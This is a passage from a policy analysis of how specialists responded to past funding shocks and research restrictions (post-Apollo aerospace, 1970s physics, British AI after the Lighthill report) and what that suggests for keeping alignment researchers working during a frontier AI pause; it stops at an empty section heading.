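# Where researchers went after past funding shocks and research restrictions, and what this suggests for an AI pause

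## The question and how it can be answered

A frontier pause is a halt or slowdown, for a fixed or open-ended period, in developing AI models stronger than today's best. People who favour one usually want to give researchers time to work out how to keep powerful systems under control before anyone builds stronger ones. The value of a pause therefore depends partly on what happens to those researchers while it lasts. If frontier AI development stopped for months or years, would alignment researchers stay in the field, and could they still do their work?

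Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems more capable, whether or not it makes them safer. The two overlap in practice, since training a model to follow instructions more faithfully can make it both safer and more useful, and some engineers could do either kind of work. Counts of alignment researchers can therefore differ a lot depending on where the boundary is drawn.

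No long pause in frontier AI development has happened yet, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields that suddenly lost their funding or their permission to work. A funding shock is a sudden, largely unexpected loss of the money that pays for a field or project. The work stays legal, so specialists who find other funding can continue. A research restriction is a rule that forbids certain research, or forbids paying for it from certain funds, while other money may remain. Under a restriction, a specialist may have a salary and a laboratory but still not be free to run the experiment.

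Funding shocks hit American aerospace engineers and physicists after the Apollo build-up, British AI researchers after the critical Lighthill report of 1973, and Soviet scientists after 1991. They also hit physicists after Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider (a giant particle accelerator) in 1993, and US researchers during the grant delays and cuts of 2025 and 2026. Restrictions stopped some biologists from splicing genes or making viruses more dangerous, and kept US stem-cell scientists from using federal money for much of their work after 2001. Further evidence comes from the skills that vanished when production programmes stopped, and from AI safety researchers who have already lost a funder or a team.

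A frontier pause would not match any of these closely. It would restrict capabilities research and affect alignment researchers mostly indirectly, because the rule was too broad, their employer lost income, or they had no new models to study. How much it affected them would depend on the kind of pause.

### The forms a pause could take

The mildest proposal is a wait between models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a US law. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their successors. Under the proposed clause, quoted in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), a markedly stronger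 new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a period that a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

The ban restricts what the new model may be used for, so under its wording alignment researchers could use it from the first day. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that safety and security staff may use the model during those two weeks. However, the clause provides no money for safety work.

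Capabilities researchers would keep working too, using the previous model. Gould and Bostock therefore find, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), that even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far smarter than people at every mental task) by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from modelling by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they are not independent, and he stresses how uncertain his are. The exact delay hardly matters for careers, though, because research would never stop under such a rule, and it is hard to see why anyone would leave the field over it.

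Anthropic's conduct gives a small first piece of evidence about what staff do when a company slows down. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company delayed pretraining its next models, the first and largest stage of building them, from November to January. In recent months it had also moved dozens of technical staff from capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were due to follow, including several very senior people. This movement was towards safety work, the opposite of what one might fear, but it is weak evidence because the staff stayed at the same company, the delay lasts only weeks, the company chose it, and the figures come from its chief executive and combine alignment with security. Research also continued during the delay. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay holds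 back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

Amodei's essay also proposes a rule that could be much more restrictive, letting the government block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders published a similar idea hours later. Such a block would have no fixed length, because it would end when the safeguards were good enough. It would also give companies a commercial reason to keep their alignment researchers, whose results would be needed to end it. That incentive might keep more people in their jobs than a formal exemption would, at least while the company could still pay them.

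An internationally agreed slowdown is harder to describe, because the best-known text on it specifies almost nothing. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted with 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They ask for the means to slow down later and do not call for a slowdown now. The letter sets no threshold or duration, and it neither exempts safety research nor proposes funding for it. The signatories want the option of slowing down so that there is time to address emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight, which only makes sense if people continue that work during a slowdown.

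The signatories also want different things. One OpenAI employee who signed is against stopping at all, while a colleague, Micah Carroll, thinks the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that came before his legislative proposals, Amodei (2026) hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had, whereas they can learn a lot from current models about how things go wrong. If he is right, alignment researchers could work for quite a while on the models they already have. A year or two may be far too short, though. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

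The most demanding proposal is a halt under treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China, and a halt that could last decades. Its main limit applies to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

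- Above 10²⁴ operations, the coalition would forbid training. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times that much.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and would work under monitoring.
- Below 10²², they could train freely.

Nobody could gather more computing power outside monitored facilities than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025. People could keep using existing AI systems.

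The treaty would restrict research as well as training, since better algorithms can make up for smaller training runs. Scher and colleagues want these restrictions to be as narrow as possible, covering research that advances towards superintelligence or would help someone evade verification. On that description, much alignment research would stay legal. Researchers could probably still study the inner workings of existing models, but they could not start a very large training run to watch bad behaviour emerge. The legal status of a new training method that makes models both more obedient and more capable would be unclear. The proposal's abstract covers prohibitions and verification but mentions no fund for safety researchers. This seems to me the plan's main weakness, since the halt is meant to last until the critical alignment problems are solved, and researchers need funding as well as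 permission to solve them.

A looser version of an open-ended halt also has popular backing. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, collected more than 50,000 signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. The ban would last until most scientists agreed that developers would keep the technology safe and under control, and until the public firmly supported developing it. Nobody can predict when those conditions would be met, so a researcher deciding whether to wait would have to guess how long the ban would last.

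A single company could also stop alone, as Häggström wants Anthropic to do. Its staff could then easily move to competitors that carried on. A treaty that bound every company would remove that option for capabilities researchers, while alignment researchers' choices would depend more on who was still paying them.

### Five things a specialist can do

After a funding shock or a restriction, specialists do one of five things, or several in turn. They can stay, continuing the same research where they are, perhaps on less money or on bridge funding (temporary money meant to keep people in a field until regular support resumes). They can change field, which counts as exit from the field if the new work no longer uses or develops their specialism. An alignment researcher who joins a capabilities team has changed field, even if they still work in the same building. They can change sector, for example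 by taking the same research from a university to a company or from a company to a government institute. They can move abroad, which is one form of relocation. Relocation also includes moving to another state within one country, because rules and money can differ between states. They can also return to the field or country they left and resume their earlier work.

Which of these options people choose depends heavily on their outside option, the best job open to them if they leave. The recorded outcome also depends on when they are surveyed. A physicist who spends three years at a bank and then comes back counts as a loss in a survey after one year and as a success after five.

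Even a perfect record of who stayed would answer only half of the opening question, because a headcount does not measure tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use in their work but documents do not fully record. A team can keep most of its members and still lose the two people who knew how to make the apparatus work.

### Why a count of leavers is not enough

Surveys of what people intend to do are the easiest evidence to collect after a shock. They are decent evidence of mood and may give early warning, but they do not show how many people moved. Researchers who have just lost a grant can quickly tick "considering leaving the country", but to leave they need a job offer, a visa and often a job for their partner. The angriest researchers may also be the most likely to respond. Surveys can miss departures too, because some people who intend to stay may have to leave when their contracts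 run out. The same caution applies to companies. For example, the dozens of staff Anthropic had already moved are better evidence than the hundred or more still on their way.

Actual moves are harder to trace, and the successful ones are the easiest to find. A scientist who becomes a professor abroad publishes papers with a new address, while one who fails to find a post there and takes up unrelated work leaves almost no record. Interviews with prominent emigrants therefore make leaving look better than it was for the typical leaver. Publication records avoid some of this bias because they start from everyone who was active before the shock, but an author who disappears from them may have quit research, retired, died, or joined a company that doesn't publish its results. That last possibility would be a serious problem in AI, where much of the work happens inside companies.

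Some of the people who leave a field after a shock would have left anyway, because people quit every field every year, for better pay or for reasons that have nothing to do with policy. Suppose that a field of 1,000 specialists loses its main funder and 140 of them leave within a year. If 50 used to leave in an ordinary year, the increase is 90. If a recession began in the same year, some of those 90 would probably have left even without the funding loss.

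Difference-in-differences is a method for dealing with this. It compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. In this invented example, field A lost its funder and field B, a comparable field of the same size, did not:

| | Left in the year before | Left in the year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field A (lost its funder) | 5% | 14% | +9 points |
| Field B (kept its funder) | 6% | 9% | +3 points |

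Field B's rise of 3 points is an estimate of how much field A would have risen in the recession without the funding shock. Subtracting it from field A's rise of 9 points leaves 6 points, so the estimated effect of the shock is 60 people out of 1,000, less than half of the 140 in the raw count.

The method assumes that, without the shock, the rate of leaving would have changed by the same amount in both fields, even if the rates started at different levels. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years. The comparison fails if the shock also affects field B. For example, if people from field A take jobs in field B and push others out, field B's rate rises and the estimate is too small. The estimate is also distorted if specialists see the cut coming and leave early, because the "year before" is then no longer an ordinary year.

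Both problems would be severe in a frontier pause. People have publicly debated a pause since at least 2023, so some researchers may already have chosen their jobs with it in mind. A treaty that bound every country would leave no obvious field B, because the halt would also affect other software and machine-learning workers.

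## Aerospace engineers and physicists after the Apollo build-up, 1968 to 1973

Several shocks hit American aerospace within about four years, so it is hard to say how much damage each did. The fullest account is *Reemployment Assistance For Engineers, Scientists, And Technicians*, a 1973 review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. According to GAO, the trouble began in 1968. The Department of Defense, the industry's biggest customer, cut spending, then cut it further as the country withdrew from Vietnam. NASA scaled back as the Apollo programme ran down. In 1971 Congress cancelled the supersonic transport, a planned passenger jet. A general recession also made airlines reluctant to order new aircraft.

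The funding behind many of these jobs had started to shrink earlier. Mody (2013), in *Santa Barbara physics and the long 1970s*, notes that federal spending on research and development fell for a decade after 1966 and, adjusted for inflation, did not regain its peak until 1983. By that measure, an engineer who lost a job in 1970 would have waited thirteen years for a full recovery.

In April 1971 the Department of Labor estimated that 75,000 to 100,000 engineers, scientists and technicians from aerospace and defence were unemployed. The official unemployment rates look milder. *An Analysis of the Validity of Commercial Industry Employment Barriers* (Ware, 1973), a doctoral dissertation by a former aerospace engineer, cites government figures showing that unemployment among all engineers rose from 0.7% in 1968 to 2.9% in 1971. Among aerospace engineers it reached 5.3% late that year. A critic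 from an association of technical professionals thought 10% was more realistic for scientists and engineers. Even a correct rate would understate the loss to the field, because an engineer who now sold insurance counted as employed.

Ware also estimated how many aerospace scientists and engineers worked in three areas with heavy layoffs:

| | 1968 | 1969 | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
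| Cape Kennedy, Florida | 10,400 | 9,700 | 7,900 | 6,800 | 6,600 |
| Atlanta, Georgia | 9,000 | 10,400 | 8,800 | 7,700 | 6,700 |
| Huntsville, Alabama | 5,500 | 4,900 | 4,700 | 4,600 | 4,600 |

These places depended on different customers, so comparing them gives a crude way to separate the shocks. Cape Kennedy, NASA's launch site, lost 37% of these jobs over the four years. In Atlanta, where one aircraft company did most of the aerospace work, employment was still growing in 1969 and then fell by 36% in three years. The end of Apollo therefore can't explain all the losses, since Atlanta lost about as large a share as Cape Kennedy. The figures are rough because Ware took a quarter of total employment in broader categories of industry, and they would be wrong if firms shed engineers faster or slower than other staff.

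Around 1970, Time reported that total employment at Cape Kennedy had dropped from 24,000 to 17,500 in a year. Space contractors there set up an employment service and invited more than 100 organisations, including life insurers, boat builders and the CIA, to interview people. The contractors found 600 jobs for 2,000 men. One engineer who had earned $15,000 a year ended up packing groceries for $1.65 an hour.

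### Waiting for the old job

GAO found that many of the people who lost their jobs put off looking for work because they hoped their employers would take them back, and that they resisted moving into related fields at lower pay. Green (1972) found the same attitude in interviews for *Aerospace Manpower Transfer to Small Business Enterprises*, a study for NASA in four Californian counties. Unemployed professionals were doubtful about a big career change, which they felt would waste much of their education and experience, and they expected society to want their skills again soon.

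In 1971, it was reasonable to expect aerospace work to recover. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aerospace Facts and Figures 1971/72* (1971) estimated that the money available to Defense and NASA for aerospace products would rise by about $1 billion in the 1972 fiscal year, to about $18 billion. Time's *The Troubled Blue Yonder* listed large new orders that the armed forces and NASA expected to place from 1971, including the B-1 bomber, a reusable space shuttle and a space station. An engineer who read this could sensibly turn down a worse job for a few months. A researcher in an open-ended AI pause would face much the same choice, with even less information about when work would resume.

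Pay made it harder to give up on aerospace. The typical participant in the government's reemployment programme was 35 to 54 years old, had spent 11 to 20 years in a highly specialised area, and had earned $10,000 to $15,000 a year. In the programme's early data, most professionals who found new jobs took a pay cut, which averaged about $2,500 a year, or between a sixth and a quarter of the typical old salary.

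Labor Department staff had believed that aerospace workers followed contracts around the country, but about half of those registered with one private employment agency would not relocate. The department told GAO that people were especially reluctant to leave California and Florida. The employment agency had about 1,000 of these specialists registered and about 800 related openings, yet it placed only 10 to 20% of the specialists. A shortage of vacancies was therefore only part of the problem there, and many of the openings were presumably in the wrong place, paid too little or required different experience.

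Most laid-off professionals were not out of work for very long. Among those Ware surveyed from late 1972, people who had been unemployed at some point averaged 19 weeks without work, though the spread was wide. More than a quarter of those who had left aerospace were still unemployed when they answered. Green writes that 10 to 15% of unemployed aerospace professionals would need more help than any existing or proposed programme offered.

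### A national programme and a few small courses

President Nixon authorised the Technology Mobilization and Reemployment Program on 2 April 1971, shortly after the supersonic transport's cancellation. The Labor Department gave it $42 million for two years. Studies of where aerospace skills might be useful took $2 million of this, and the rest was for direct help. An unemployed engineer could get up to $500 to travel to a distant interview and up to $1,200 to move house for a job. The programme could also pay for classroom courses, or pay an employer up to $2,700 for the unproductive time of someone learning on the job.

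The department expected to give financial help to 30,000 people. GAO compared these goals with the results up to March 1973:

| Type of help | Goal (people) | People helped | Share of budget spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job search grants | 10,000 | 4,594 | 18% |
| Relocation grants | 10,000 | 1,819 | 11% |
| Retraining | 10,000 | 3,952 | 22% |
| Total | 30,000 | 10,365 | 19% |

This aid scheme left four-fifths of its money for direct help unspent while tens of thousands of specialists were unemployed.

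The placement figures are unreliable, and the true number is unknown. The department reported that it had helped 29,855 of 50,424 applicants find jobs, about 75% of its goal of 40,000. GAO's auditors checked the records and found that local offices had claimed placements for people who had never registered, and had often claimed credit with no evidence that they had helped.

GAO blamed much of the shortfall on local offices searching for openings mainly in their own areas, which had the most unemployed engineers. The Los Angeles office contacted about 180 employers over several months, identified an estimated 316 openings and sent 1,025 applicants to them. Employers hired 26. Some of the openings were not real because firms only wanted a list of candidates for later. Other agencies were also sending people to the same jobs. In nearby Van Nuys, a radio and mail advertising campaign had produced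 42 listed positions for about 1,100 participants.

A wider search may not have done much better. The Seattle office used lists of vacancies from other cities, but in the two months GAO checked, it made 246 referrals and no placements. The Labor Department also objected that people who travelled to distant interviews had mostly found the opening themselves or through a friend, and that employers often tailored the job to the person, so another applicant could not simply take it. This seems plausible for senior specialists. GAO accepted that the recession was a large obstacle and that such a programme would work better if only one industry were in trouble.

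The small retraining courses did much better. The National Society of Professional Engineers sent research teams to 14 cities to find out which industries could use former aerospace staff. The teams estimated that about 55,000 jobs might open up by 1975 in fields such as health care, food, transport and pollution control. The society then ran courses for 11 of these industries. By January 1973, 302 of the 329 people who enrolled had jobs, most of them in the occupation they had trained for.

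GAO drew a random sample of 110 people who had received grants for the programme's ordinary classroom training. Excluding those still in training and those whose status was unknown, 61 of 85 (72%) had jobs, compared with 92% for the engineers' society. Of those 61, 42 were working in the occupation they had trained for. The ordinary courses were also less closely matched to vacancies. The Van Nuys office was recruiting engineers for a business programming course while 33 experienced business programmers in the area were already looking for work. Of 20 people who had qualified as mathematics teachers, only two were teaching mathematics, although a large school district in the county had 25 openings that the office did not know about.

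Checking job demand before designing the course probably explains some of the gap between the two. Some of it may also come from who enrolled, since motivated people with good prospects might have found work anyway. GAO does not report how the society chose its 329 participants, and there was no control group of similar engineers without training.

A bigger problem with using these courses as a model for retaining researchers is that they succeeded by moving people out of aerospace. A job in pollution control was a good outcome for the engineer and the Labor Department, but anyone who wanted to build rockets again a few years later had lost that engineer to another field.

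### Who went back to aerospace

Ware's dissertation comes closest to answering whether they would have come back. He collected names from aerospace firms around Huntsville, Cape Kennedy and Atlanta, mostly of people laid off since January 1971. His questionnaire reached 614 of them, and 389 (63%) replied. The average respondent was 41 and had 12.6 years of aerospace experience. A few had left voluntarily, and 38 were still in their jobs but expected to lose them.

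Of the 351 who had left, 138 had since received an offer to return to aerospace, from their old employer or another one. Of these, 63 accepted and 75, slightly more than half, refused. About 18% of the 351 had therefore returned to aerospace within two years or so. The main limit on return was the number of offers, since three in five had never received one.

Ware draws a stronger conclusion, that engineers who had settled in commercial jobs were unlikely to go back. His figures on real offers do not quite support this, because 75 refusals out of 138 is, by his own test, too close to an even split to show that most would refuse. He relies more on a hypothetical question, which 325 people answered. Of these, 153 would have refused an aerospace job, 30 would have accepted one without reservations, and 142 would have accepted on conditions, most often that the job was permanent. The share willing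 to return was therefore 9% or 53%, depending on whether the conditional answers count as refusals or acceptances. A better reading is that many still wanted the work but no longer trusted the industry to keep them.

When real and hypothetical answers are combined, 60% of respondents under 35 rejected a return, compared with 26% of those aged 50 or over. Younger people presumably had better alternatives and had invested less in their old specialism. If the same holds elsewhere, a field that reopens after a long stop will get back a larger share of its older members than of its younger ones.

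Many of those who had left aerospace were happy with the change. Of the 191 people working outside the industry, 99 found their new job substantially better for satisfaction and motivation, 24 found it slightly better, and 45 found it worse. These figures cover only people who had found work, and people may come to prefer the job they ended up with, but the result is evidence against the idea that displaced specialists all want to return.

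Ware's second survey, of the largest commercial employers in the three states, partly contradicts GAO. The Labor Department had listed employers' suspicion that aerospace people would go back at the first opportunity as one obstacle to hiring them. Of the 175 firms in Ware's sample, 95 were reluctant to hire aerospace people, but only 30 gave this suspicion as a reason. Only seven firms reported an unusually high turnover of aerospace people who had gone back. Still, 39% of firms said it would help if applicants could assure them that the job was not a stopgap, so the worry was fairly common even if it seldom decided whether they hired someone. Both the firms and the engineers pointed more often to overspecialisation. The obstacle that engineers mentioned most was a lack of experience outside aerospace.

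Ware's survey underrepresents people who moved away. He left out those laid off before 1971 because the post office was unlikely to forward their mail, and by then several firms at Cape Kennedy and the main one in Atlanta had already made most of their cuts. The survey also ended before the Space Shuttle programme did most of its hiring and before the defence build-up of the 1980s. How many of these engineers came back for that work is unclear. Ware recommended research into what would happen if the country suddenly needed aerospace specialists and they refused to leave their commercial jobs.

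### Keeping a research team together until the last day

The closure of NASA's Electronics Research Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, went differently. NASA announced on 29 December 1969 that it would shut the center within six months. *A Report on the Closing of the NASA Electronics Research Center* (Myers, 1970) describes the process. Boyd Myers ran the closure and was pleased with it, so his judgements need some caution, but his counts of where people went are specific.

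In January 1970, NASA told all 826 permanent staff at the centre, 438 of them technical professionals, that their jobs would end on 30 June. This cost more in salaries than dismissing them in monthly batches, but it gave people longer to find jobs and avoided the disruption of a staged layoff under federal rules, in which some employees can displace others. Many secretaries left early because Boston had plenty of work for them, but almost all the researchers stayed.

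They had a reason to stay, because rumours had circulated since January that the Department of Transportation might take over the site. The White House confirmed the takeover in March, and on 1 July the department hired 396 of the staff for a new centre for transport research. Another 75 people went to other government agencies and 44 to other parts of NASA. By closing day, 741 of the 826 had jobs. Myers thought that if the research groups had dispersed, the Department of Transportation would have needed two years or more to assemble an equally good staff.

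Many employees put off accepting other jobs in the hope of rescue, but the department did not make firm offers until June. Myers thinks many people may have lost opportunities as a result. Of the 85 who had no job at the end, 63 were technical professionals, many of them physicists, chemists and electronics engineers. About 14% of the technical professionals were left without work, compared with 6% of everyone else. As NASA had predicted, basic researchers were the hardest to place.

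NASA's attempt to give the centre's staff priority for its own vacancies did not help much either. It circulated a list of their names, but managers seemed to treat being on the list as a mark against a person, even though the staff had done nothing wrong. Other schemes that label people as displaced in order to help them may have the same effect.

Not all of the 396 people at the new centre continued their old research. NASA paid for some of its projects to continue there and lent equipment to universities that took up others, but the new employer wanted work on transport. Much of the team therefore stayed where it was and changed field. This preserved the working relationships and part of the tacit knowledge, but the original research programme broke up.

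### Physicists, old and new

The same fall in federal money, together with the recession, ended a long boom in physics. American universities had awarded about 500 physics PhDs in 1955, about 1,000 in 1965 and more than 1,500 in 1970. According to Physics Today (2018), the American Institute of Physics' placement service listed 514 jobs for 449 PhD physicists in 1962, 253 jobs for 989 applicants in 1968, and 53 jobs for 1,053 applicants in 1971. These figures count only the vacancies that employers sent to one service, and employers have less need to advertise when applicants are plentiful, so the real ratio was less extreme. Still, jobs did become scarce, and forecasters had not expected it. A 1964 report had predicted that a shortage of physicists would cause a crisis around 1970.

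In the first year or two of the job shortage, new PhD physicists looking for work fared better than experienced ones, even though a department short of money can stop hiring more easily than it can dismiss professors. Europhysics News' *More Physicists than Jobs in the USA* (1971) summarises a report by an American Physical Society committee, which estimated that about 3,000 PhD physicists competed for 2,000 positions in 1970. About 1,100 of the 1,500 new PhDs (73%) found an acceptable position, compared with 900 of the roughly 1,500 experienced physicists (60%). New PhDs were cheaper and more mobile, and their professors helped them find posts. An experienced physicist on a temporary contract, or in a junior faculty post that the university could no longer afford to renew, had much less support.

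Many of these experienced physicists left the field. In November 1970 the institute surveyed people with PhDs and work experience who had used its placement service that year, and 202 replied. Of these, 60% were making extensive use of their physics, 32% definitely were not, and 7% were underemployed. The committee combined the last two groups when it said that "close to 40%" had left physics, which uses "left" slightly loosely. The survey also covered only job seekers, who were a minority of physicists. The committee estimated that about 1,500 PhDs in total had left physics, or about 7% of the roughly 20,000 in the country in 1967.

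About 14% of 1970's physics graduates left the United States, though half of them were foreign citizens, some of whom may have been going home. Close to 100 American graduates took jobs in Western Europe, about ten times the usual number. Europhysics News doubted that Europe could absorb many more, because its governments were restricting research budgets too.

The lasting effect was on later students, who could see what had happened to those who chose physics during the boom. Annual physics PhD awards fell from a peak of about 1,600 at the start of the 1970s to about 1,000 at the end, according to *Postwar Employment Bubble Bursts*. Because training takes years, a student who turned away from physics in 1970 would have affected these figures only from the middle of the decade.

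Some decline was overdue. The committee had warned in 1971 that the country would need no more than 1,400 new PhDs a year through the decade, and perhaps fewer. More than 1,000 advanced students were then training in particle physics, a subfield that employed only about 1,500 PhDs and was not growing, and at least three-quarters of them would have to work in something else. (Particle physicists had a similar shock two decades later, when Congress cancelled their new accelerator.) But the decline also left physics with an uneven age structure. Nelson and Vogel (1995) argue that the events around 1970 froze the membership of American physics.

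Physics Today describes another consequence, the growth of temporary postdoctoral posts. Young physicists took these posts while waiting for something better, and departments found them a cheap way to staff research. The number of university postdocs across the sciences doubled between 1981 and 1998, long after the original shortage. Such posts keep people in research, but when a field relies on them for years, its newest members bear most of the uncertainty.

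A frontier pause could shrink the alignment field even if every current researcher kept a job throughout, because students might decide that the field had no future. A survey of existing staff would not show this for several years.

### Better records from California in the 1990s

The 1970s evidence comes mostly from questionnaires and officials' reports. When the end of the Cold War brought new defence cuts, researchers in California could track individual workers through government records.

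Paul Ong and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) found that half of the aerospace workers who lost their jobs in 1989 were jobless or had left California two years later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Layoffs Lead to Chronic Joblessness*. Workers laid off during a one-year period in 1991 and 1992 did no better, with only 16% finding new jobs quickly and a third out of work for more than seven months. The Los Angeles Times' *Chronic Joblessness Seen in State's Aerospace Industry* reported that 41% of engineers were unemployed for at least 27 weeks, almost the same share as for workers over 55.

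The researchers tracked how long people drew unemployment insurance and whether they later worked for a Californian company. This is much better than a survey, but it misses jobs outside California, which is a serious gap for this report. An engineer who moved to an aerospace job in Seattle would be counted in the same half as someone who never worked again, so the headline figure combines relocation with long-term unemployment.

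*Life After Cutbacks*, from the policy research institute RAND, tested the assumption that aerospace workers suffered more than workers in comparable industries. *Special government assistance to defense-dependent industry workers*, which also used Californian administrative data, found that some aerospace workers suffered substantially, but that their experience was not appreciably different from that of other workers who made durable goods. On that evidence, the case for giving them special government help was weak.

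The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Ong's team found that aerospace workers fared badly, and the comparison showed that coming from aerospace did not make their outcomes much worse. Someone who read only the UCLA figures would blame defence cuts for hardship that the Californian recession was also causing among workers in other factories. The comparison may still understate the difference, because some of those factories probably supplied aerospace firms and so suffered from the defence cuts too. It also groups all aerospace workers together, though engineers with rare skills may have fared differently from machinists, whose skills were easier to use elsewhere.

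None of these Californian figures measures whether people kept their skills. Vernez, Dardia and colleagues (1996), in *California's Shrinking Defense Contractors*, found that most of the small suppliers they studied had cut staff, but that managers believed their firms could return to peak production within a few months if necessary. Only new orders would test that belief, and engineers who later wanted to revive Apollo's rocket engines found that some of the know-how had gone.

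## British AI researchers after the Lighthill report of 1973

Unlike the aerospace engineers, who lost their jobs because their customers stopped buying, British AI researchers lost the confidence of their main funder after an eminent outsider concluded that the central part of their field was failing. Nobody forbade the work, so this was a funding shock, not a research restriction. The lean decade that followed became known as an "AI winter", a period when money for AI and belief in it both shrink. The Lighthill report did less damage than the usual account claims, in which it destroyed British AI and the best researchers left for America. Nobody seems to have counted how many left.

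### Lighthill's survey

By 1971 the Science Research Council, the main funder of research in British universities, was receiving more and more applications for AI projects. The two main groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. Edinburgh also wanted a PDP-10, an expensive American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill for an independent view of the field. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids and had never worked in AI. He spent about two months reading and talking to researchers, and finished in 1972. The council published his survey the next year with four replies, and *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) reproduces the collection.

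Lighthill's survey was less independent than it looked. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's private papers to show that the council had given him a preliminary steer. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticisms to a principle he held throughout his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. Because of that principle, he was always likely to judge basic AI research badly.

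The council's own computing committee had also reviewed the subject by June 1972, and had singled out machine intelligence for more support. Donald Michie, who founded the Edinburgh group, points this out in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Michie, 1990), his reply to an article of the same name. British AI researchers therefore had good reason to expect more funding. Part of what they lost was this expected money, which a record of cancelled grants would not show.

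Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Advanced automation meant getting machines to do useful jobs that people did, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of a chemical. Computer-based study of the central nervous system meant building models of how brains and minds work and comparing them with experiments. The third category, which he called both "building robots" and a "bridge" between the other two, covered machines and programs that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, for example by playing chess or stacking toy blocks. He thought automation and the study of the nervous system had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped. He thought the bridge had mostly failed, and without it he saw no reason to treat AI as one field.

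Lighthill's general explanation for the disappointments was the combinatorial explosion. A program that reasons from a store of facts may have to consider many combinations of them, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of facts. Ten facts have 1,024 possible combinations (2¹⁰), 20 have about a million, and 40 have about a trillion. Faster hardware barely helps. If a program had to check every combination, a computer a million times as fast could handle only about 20 more facts in the same time.

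Programs got round the combinatorial explosion with heuristics, or rules of thumb for where to search. Lighthill observed that people had to supply these rules, so a program did well only in a narrow area that its programmers understood thoroughly. The best chess programs played like a good county club player, and he credited even that mostly to the human skill behind their formula for judging positions. He thought a highly general system that could learn for itself from a large body of knowledge was unrealistic before the end of the century. That forecast held, although such systems arrived in the decades after.

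Lighthill knew of one awkward counterexample, a program by Terry Winograd at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that could hold a conversation about blocks on a table. He praised it warmly, but he thought the combinatorial explosion would make the method fail on any much wider subject.

Lighthill expected the field to split within 25 years, with work on automation joining engineering and work on brain models joining psychology and neurobiology. His published survey made no costed recommendations, and he had removed his comments on particular British projects, so nobody could have worked out from the text alone which grants to end.

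### A divided field replies

Stuart Sutherland, an experimental psychologist at Sussex, argued that the middle category was basic research aimed at finding general principles of intelligent behaviour. Automation and brain modelling needed its ideas and the people it trained. Michie made a similar case by comparing robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of airflow. Aerodynamics, not the tunnel, links aircraft design to the study of bird flight. He also complained that Lighthill had read the leading American researchers without asking for their opinions.

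John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of AI, went further in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He wrote that Lighthill's three categories had no place for the field's main scientific activity, studying how problems can be solved regardless of whether a person, an animal or a machine is solving them. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is a person or a machine. McCarthy added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that most of them used the word "heuristics" to mean finding ways to reduce it.

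This answers the charge that researchers had overlooked the problem, but not the charge that they were failing to solve it, which McCarthy partly accepted. He thought AI had been only moderately successful, that some inventors of general methods had promised too much, and that many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how.

Two of the four published replies largely supported Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with him and called "artificial intelligence" a rather pernicious label for a mixed bunch of activities, but thought it would be disastrous to conclude that AI did not deserve support. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked alongside Michie at Edinburgh, valued AI mainly for what it could teach about human thought, and suggested the name "cognitive science" for that work. He also sympathised with Sutherland's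 defence of basic AI and thought Lighthill paid too much attention to the brain's hardware, so Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, slightly overstates the case in placing him firmly on Lighthill's side. Even so, a funder who wanted to refuse support could find reasons in the views of an Edinburgh researcher.

Alignment research could be vulnerable in the same way. Researchers in the field disagree about which of its methods are worth pursuing, and a funder who wanted to save money during a pause could quote one group against another.

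### The cuts that followed

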